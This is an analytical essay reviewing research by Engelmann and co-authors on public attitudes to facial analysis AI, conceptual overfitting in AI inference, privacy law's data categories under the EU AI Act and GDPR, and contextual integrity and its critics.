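*AI-Competent Individuals and Laypeople Tend to Oppose Facial Analysis AI* (Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues, 2022) examines whether people who understand the technology judge it differently. The study compared 122 people with AI competence, recruited among graduate and doctoral students in Europe, with 122 laypeople from the Mechanical Turk sample. It measured the students' competence with a quiz rather than self-reports. It also included a validation group of 102 European undergraduates, who were closer to the AI students in age and background.

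The AI students and laypeople did not differ significantly on any of the eight inferences, and all three groups were more critical of the inferences when used for hiring than for advertising. In giving their reasons, AI students more often raised ethical concerns and discrimination, while both lay groups talked more about relevance.

Some of that contrast may have little to do with AI knowledge. When discussing character traits in hiring, laypeople from Mechanical Turk used 57% of their arguments to say that a photo is inadequate evidence, compared with 38% for the AI students. But the figure was 39% for the undergraduates, a group that excluded anyone with high AI competence. Age, country or recruitment method could explain the gap.

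The matching ratings are also weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because the study had only about 60 people from each main group in each scenario and could easily have missed moderate differences. Ullstein and colleagues acknowledge that the AI students they surveyed were young and that nobody from industry took part, so the results provide little evidence about the views of engineers who build commercial systems.

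### Four countries

The next study, *Attitudes Toward Facial Analysis AI* (Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues, 2024), surveyed a much larger sample of 4,468 people: 1,123 in Argentina, 1,107 in Kenya, 1,068 in Japan and 1,170 in the United States. The researchers aimed to match each sample to its country's population by age and gender. They kept the advertising and hiring scenarios but replaced assertiveness and likability with age and beauty.

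People in all four countries tended to oppose inferences about intelligence and trustworthiness. They disagreed much more about skin colour and beauty, both within and between countries. Kenyans favoured inferences most, with 53% of their arguments supporting one, followed by Americans (42%), Argentinians (38%) and Japanese (31%). In every country, participants called inferences irrelevant more often when the purpose was hiring.

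Ullstein and colleagues conclude that there is no "common sense" facial classification. Their results support this for skin colour and beauty, but the shared opposition to judging intelligence or trustworthiness suggests that people may agree more readily on what software should not infer.

Small differences between the country percentages could come from classification errors. The researchers hand-coded thousands of answers and used language models to classify all 35,579. The final models had an F1 score of 0.71, where 1 is perfect and both missed and wrongly assigned labels lower the score. Classification errors are less likely to explain the gap between Kenya and Japan, but culture may not be the cause either. About half of the Kenyan participants were under 35, compared with a fifth of the Japanese, and the researchers avoid offering a cultural explanation.

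### What public opinion can contribute

One objection to all these studies is that public acceptance does not make a practice right, since a majority can approve of something unfair or overestimate what software can do. Online samples may also underrepresent the people with the most to lose. For example, the thesis cites a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that facial analysis software made the most errors when classifying the gender of darker-skinned women. An average over thousands of respondents gives no special weight to these women's views. The later quotas for age and gender make a sample more like a country's population, but do not ensure that it represents the people such software misclassifies.

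Engelmann and his co-authors answer that public judgements should complement philosophical analysis, not replace it. At present, the organisations that commission image datasets decide what a face may mean, and the workers who label the images have little room to object. The authors argue that ordinary users should at least have a voice when those with power answer to nobody. Surveys can also reveal bad arguments that are gaining support and show when social norms change.

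That is a good case for listening to people, but it doesn't tell researchers when to defer to them. Engelmann mostly doesn't defer to participants, and judges their views by his own standard of evidence. He writes that participants who reject inferences about intelligence confirm his earlier conceptual argument, while those who accept such inferences as useful have fallen into a pitfall.

Participation matters more when people notice something the researchers missed. Engelmann and Grossklags wrote in 2019 that labels such as "woman" could not be argued against, but participants in the later surveys objected that many people don't fit a choice between male and female. Others pointed out that lighting can distort skin colour and that skin colour doesn't establish race. Engelmann takes up these objections in his thesis and denies that gender is a common-sense inference. The value of the objections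 depends on the reasons given, not on how many participants gave them. Still, none of the participants gained any control over a real system.

### The European rules

The April 2024 text of the European Union's AI Act, which Ullstein and colleagues discuss, bans systems that use biometric data, such as facial images, to infer someone's race, political views, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data in law enforcement, or minor features of other products, such as filters for trying on goods online. The Act also bans software that infers emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety purposes. It allows other emotion recognition but classifies it as high-risk.

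Ullstein and colleagues say that their results support recent policy. The results support treating employment as especially sensitive, but respondents' objections do not match the legal bans. Respondents were most opposed to judging intelligence and trustworthiness, and neither is on the list of banned categories. They were fairly tolerant of inferring emotions, even in hiring, where the average rating in the four-country study was 3.7, slightly on the side of agreement. The surveys had no questions about religion, politics or sexual orientation, so they cannot show whether the public supports those bans.

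The authors criticize the emotion ban as too narrow. The Act records serious concerns about the scientific basis of emotion detection but prohibits it only in certain settings. A shop may still use such software under the high-risk rules, although a customer's face is no better evidence of emotion than an employee's.

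## Privacy and AI inference: the work at Cornell Tech

In their 2025 paper, Engelmann and Nissenbaum defend the use of data categories in privacy law against scholars who think AI has made them useless. Privacy laws in the European Union, the United States, Canada and China depend on such categories. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, sets stricter conditions for processing data about health or religion than for most other personal data, and China's law also treats location as sensitive. To ban software from inferring someone's race or politics, lawmakers would likewise have to decide which kinds of information deserve special protection.

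### The case against data categories

A rule that requires retailers to get permission to process health data protects very little if they can freely analyse what people buy and work out who is ill. Partly for this reason, the privacy scholar Daniel Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, calls the approach of giving sensitive data special protection a "dead end". He argues that most ordinary data can support inferences about sensitive matters, and that many laws treat data as sensitive if they support such inferences. Nearly all personal data could then count as sensitive, and most organisations would already be breaking the law. He wants the law to focus on the harm and risk that a use of data creates.

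In a 2016 book chapter, Paul Ohm and Scott Peppet considered the extreme case in which "every fact about an individual reveals every other fact about that individual". Solow-Niederman (2022) argues in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* that inference also creates a problem for laws that rely on individual control, because people can't anticipate which of their data need protection if seemingly irrelevant data can produce insights about them.

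Engelmann and Nissenbaum use the term "privacy nihilism" for giving up data categories because AI can supposedly infer "everything from everything". That is a harsh label for Solove, who wants to replace the categories but keep privacy law. Much of his case would also hold even if that extreme premise were false. If ordinary data reveal many sensitive facts, the categories protect people badly, even if most data reveal nothing of interest. Some of his other objections, such as that the categories are arbitrary and have blurry edges, don't depend on AI at all.

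### Conceptual overfitting

Conceptual overfitting occurs when developers force a complex construct, such as depression or political orientation, to fit data that represent it poorly or are irrelevant to it. It differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a machine learning model learns accidental patterns in its training data that don't recur elsewhere. A model could do well on new data and still be conceptually overfitted. Engelmann and Nissenbaum look for conceptual overfitting at three stages of development.

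The problem starts with data collection, because developers tend to use whatever data they can easily get. The paper compares them to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. In a typical project, developers gather everything available about social media users who state their party, including their likes and number of friends. They train a model to associate these data with the party, then apply it to users who haven't stated one. No one has to say what political orientation is, or why the number of someone's friends should indicate it.

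Next, developers need a ground truth, meaning labels they treat as correct. Companies that label images may give workers a fixed list of races and ask them to assign one to each person pictured. When workers disagree, the company usually adopts the majority's answer, so the finished dataset doesn't record the disagreement.

In a footnote, Engelmann and Nissenbaum liken this labelling to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of aligning language models with what people want. People choose which of two outputs they prefer, and developers use these preferences to train the model. This comparison is the paper's only discussion of AI alignment. Engelmann and Nissenbaum do not discuss whether combining people's preferences hides disagreement in the way that majority labels do.

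Other developers get their labels from questionnaires. In a 2017 study, Andrew Reece and Christopher Danforth paid online workers to complete a standard depression questionnaire and used the scores to class them as depressed or healthy. They then trained a model to predict the class from the colours in each worker's social media photos. Engelmann and Nissenbaum object that clinicians combine such questionnaires with interviews, medical history and physical examinations, so the model learned to predict a questionnaire result, which is only part of the evidence for a diagnosis. But they also ask whether the model captures depression as fully as a clinician would. That is a higher standard than Reece and Danforth set. In the line the paper quotes, they suggest using their results for early screening.

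Developers sometimes infer the construct through an intermediate inference, a practice the paper calls "proxy hopping". In a 2016 study, Olsen and Torresen used a phone's motion sensor to infer how its owner was moving, such as walking, and then inferred an emotion from that movement. Participants performed the movements to provide labels for the first step and completed a questionnaire about how they felt to provide labels for the second. Errors can accumulate across the steps. If each step were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, both steps would be right only 64% of the time.

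Engelmann and Nissenbaum use AlphaFold, the model that predicts the structure of proteins and won its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, as a contrasting case. Its developers trained it on the Protein Data Bank, to which more than 50,000 structural biologists have contributed since 1971. These scientists had a mature theory of what they were measuring and recorded it systematically. AlphaFold's success depended on decades of conceptual work that the other projects skipped, so it does not support the idea that AI can infer everything.

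The example also shows how much a model can infer once somebody has done that work. Researchers with careful clinical diagnoses and the same patients' phone records might build a much better model of depression than one based on a questionnaire. Better data may not help as much with race, because people disagree about what the categories mean, whereas experiments can establish a protein's structure.

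The last stage is evaluation. Developers test a model on data they have held back and report its accuracy, but they often choose the test data themselves and may profit from a good result. The paper cites Birhane and colleagues' analysis of 100 highly cited machine learning papers, which found that performance tests rarely went beyond curated datasets. It is also unclear how accurate a model must be before anyone should say that it works. Engelmann and Nissenbaum give the example of a model that identifies Democrats and Republicans from their faces with 72% accuracy, and say they don't know what the threshold should be.

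Somebody must also choose a cut-off that turns each probability into a decision. If a model gives an 80% probability that a person has a trait, a cut-off of 79% makes the answer yes and a cut-off of 81% makes it no. The paper calls this threshold an "accuracy cut-off", but that term confuses the model's confidence about one person with the share of people it classifies correctly.

There is a standard way to choose such a cut-off, although the authors consider these cut-offs essentially arbitrary in models that conceptually overfit. Let *p* be the probability that the person has the trait, *a* the harm of wrongly assigning it and *b* the harm of missing it. Assigning the trait has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*a*, and not assigning it has an expected harm of *pb*, so assigning it is better when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). If a wrong assignment is four times as bad as a miss, the cut-off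 should be 80%.

This calculation depends on an accurate probability, and conceptual overfitting is a reason to doubt that accuracy. A model may assign an 80% probability to someone's questionnaire result, which is not the same as an 80% probability that they are depressed. The company that picks the cut-off may also consider its own losses and ignore those of the person it classifies.

### What beginners learn about data

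The paper cites an earlier study of how beginners learn AI as evidence that AI developers overvalue the quantity of data. In *Visions of a Discipline*, Engelmann, Choksi and colleagues (2024) analysed the 20 most watched introductory AI courses in English on YouTube. They searched as a beginner might, using phrases such as "introduction to machine learning", in a private browser window on a computer they had never used for this purpose. Each video had to last at least 15 minutes and teach at least one technical concept. They stopped when the next video had fewer than a million views.

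The sample contained 92 hours of teaching videos, mostly from universities, influencers and online education organisations, with about 49 million views. Three researchers developed the codes by working through the first three videos together. They then coded a fourth independently, with strong agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect), before applying the codes to the rest.

Seventeen courses never mentioned ethics, and none mentioned accountability or discrimination. The word "bias" came up often, but only one course used it to mean anything other than a model parameter. Instructors in 18 courses presented AI in an overly positive way, and 17 courses attributed human characteristics to it or compared its performance with a human's. Only seven discussed any of its limitations.

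The findings on data relate most closely to the argument about conceptual overfitting. In eighteen courses, instructors judged models by their accuracy, and they most often blamed low accuracy on too little data. No course gave meaningful information on whether a dataset was balanced, complete or consistent. Datasets usually came ready to use, and instructors seldom explained why the data were relevant to the task. One exception was an instructor who, when discussing how to predict whether students would be good programmers, doubted that eye colour or star sign was relevant.

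These results are good evidence of what popular courses leave out, but weaker evidence about professional developers, who may learn about data quality at university or at work. The researchers also did not test what viewers learned. Lack of time explains only some of the omissions, because several courses ran for hours.

In the study, Engelmann and his co-authors also say they want introductory courses to mention the risks of disinformation, biased outputs, and socioeconomic and environmental harms. They add that easy access to AI skills also helps malicious users. They suggest that instructors discuss these problems where they arise in the technical material, for example by asking where a dataset came from and whether anyone should be using it.

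### Harm from bad predictions and good ones

Showing that an inference is poor does not protect the person it concerns. *Untangling Privacy* (2020), a law review article, describes an employer who rejects an applicant because of a health trait inferred from other data, and a landlord who uses a proxy for religion to screen out tenants. The applicant loses the job whether or not the inference is right. Engelmann and Nissenbaum agree that misclassification causes harm, and the practical lesson of their own paper is that some inferences deserve less trust than they get.

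A prediction can also be useful to a company without being conceptually sound. Insurers in much of the United States use credit scores to set premiums because they reason that people who manage money well also drive safely and look after their homes. An insurer needs only a correlation that holds among new customers, not a theory of careful driving. If photo colours reliably predicted medical claims, an insurer could use them despite the objection that they don't capture depression.

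According to the law journal article *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, the GDPR's rights to correct, delete or object to the use of personal data are much weaker for inferences, and the regulation does not give people adequate remedies for challenging those inferences.

Models can also infer personal facts well. *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* (Ogbogu, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which researchers gave GPT-4, now several generations old, a Reddit post about a commute. The writer complained of always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 correctly concluded that the writer lived in Melbourne, where hook turns are a well-known part of the traffic rules.

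One correct guess doesn't establish an error rate, but it is a difficult case for the theory of conceptual overfitting, because a city is not a contested construct and anyone can check why the clue is relevant to it. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call language models "inference machines", but the flawed inferences they examine in detail come from models trained to find correlations in photos, sensor readings and profiles. A language model can avoid some of these faults by drawing on general knowledge about the world.

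They concede that AI poses "unprecedented challenges" to privacy regulation and that laws relying only on a division between sensitive and other data face serious problems. They agree with Solove that the type of data can't settle the matter alone, but disagree with him about whether to keep it as one consideration among several.

### Governing the whole flow

Their alternative is contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory that privacy is the appropriate flow of information. Social life consists of contexts such as health care, education and commerce, each with its own purposes and norms about who may tell what to whom. Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) sets out five parameters for each norm. The check-up in the table is an example from Shvartzshnaider and Duddu's *Position* (2025). The other column changes the sender, the recipient and the transmission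 principle, which is the condition under which the information moves.

| Parameter | A check-up | A disclosure to an employer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Patient | Patient |
| Sender | Patient | Doctor |
| Recipient | Doctor | Patient's employer |
| Information type | Medical data | Medical data |
| Transmission principle | For a medical check-up | Without the patient's consent |

The information type is the same in both columns, so a rule based on type alone can't permit the first flow and forbid the second. Regulators who can use all five parameters have more options. The US health privacy law HIPAA already specifies who may receive health information and what they may do with it. The approach also weakens the defence that data are "publicly available", which the paper says OpenAI and the facial recognition company Clearview AI have used. Information that anyone can see in one setting may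 still be inappropriate to collect for another purpose.

The same approach could restrict inference. For example, a rule might let a platform show a user's photos to friends but forbid it to infer the user's health from them or sell the result to an insurer. The regulator would not have to decide whether photo colours are health data, but it would still need the category of health to write the rule, which is a good reason not to abandon categories altogether.

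The theory is harder to apply when a company infers a fact and keeps it. Nobody sent the company that fact, so it is unclear who the sender is. Engelmann and Nissenbaum acknowledge that appropriate flows of information can lead to inappropriate ones through inference. They propose giving companies duties tied to their role, like those of lawyers and teachers, but leave the details to later work.

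### Critics of contextual integrity

In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (October 2025), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis argued that the theory would erode privacy if courts adopted it as a legal standard. A judge facing a new technology would first look for a familiar context that resembles it. Supporters of the theory have compared Google's search engine to a public library, which keeps its readers' records confidential. But libraries also ask for identification before lending books, so Google's lawyers could use the same comparison to justify requiring identification from anyone who searches.

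Diamantis also thinks that companies could change the norms gradually. Users would get used to each small step, which would then become the standard for judging the next. A company that lost in court could alter the practice slightly and try again, while an individual who lost could not easily reopen the case.

Diamantis reports that the theory's developers have hardly answered their critics. Among papers by Nissenbaum and her regular co-authors, he found six that cited the critical works he lists and one that acknowledged a criticism. In her earlier work, Nissenbaum had recognised the danger of gradual change and hoped that robust social contexts would resist it. The 2025 paper contains a better reply, though it doesn't address him. It argues that an established norm is legitimate only if it supports the purposes and values of its context, so a practice does not become acceptable just because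 people are used to it. Diamantis would answer that judges must then weigh values such as freedom, efficiency and security without ranking them, which favours the side with better lawyers.

His objection is strongest against courts that apply the theory directly. A judge enforcing a detailed law such as HIPAA doesn't have to work out the purposes of medicine. But legislators and regulators have to write such laws, and Diamantis considers them more open to industry influence than judges. The theory is also easy to misapply. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reviewed nine works that used it to study language models and found that eight departed from its definition of privacy, for example by treating the theory as a way to stop sensitive data from leaking.

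Supporters of the theory have raised some of the same problems. Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider (2025) edited *The 7th PrivaCI report*, the record of a symposium on contextual integrity that brought more than 70 people to Brussels in May 2025. Speakers said the theory gives too little weight to power, and that platforms can redesign the contexts on which its norms depend. The report summarises the speakers' views, so Engelmann's role as editor doesn't show which of them he shares.

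At the symposium, Kat Roemmich, Florian Schaub and Kirsten Martin proposed adding a minimum standard of human dignity to contextual integrity. A flow of data would be unjust if it pushed any of ten basic human capabilities, such as bodily health or affiliation with others, below a set threshold, whatever the norms of the context. Diamantis similarly suggests that some practices, such as facial recognition in public spaces, might be off limits everywhere, but he doubts that a theory with such bans would still be contextual integrity. A fixed minimum would at least address his worry about gradual change, because it would not change as people got used to new practices.
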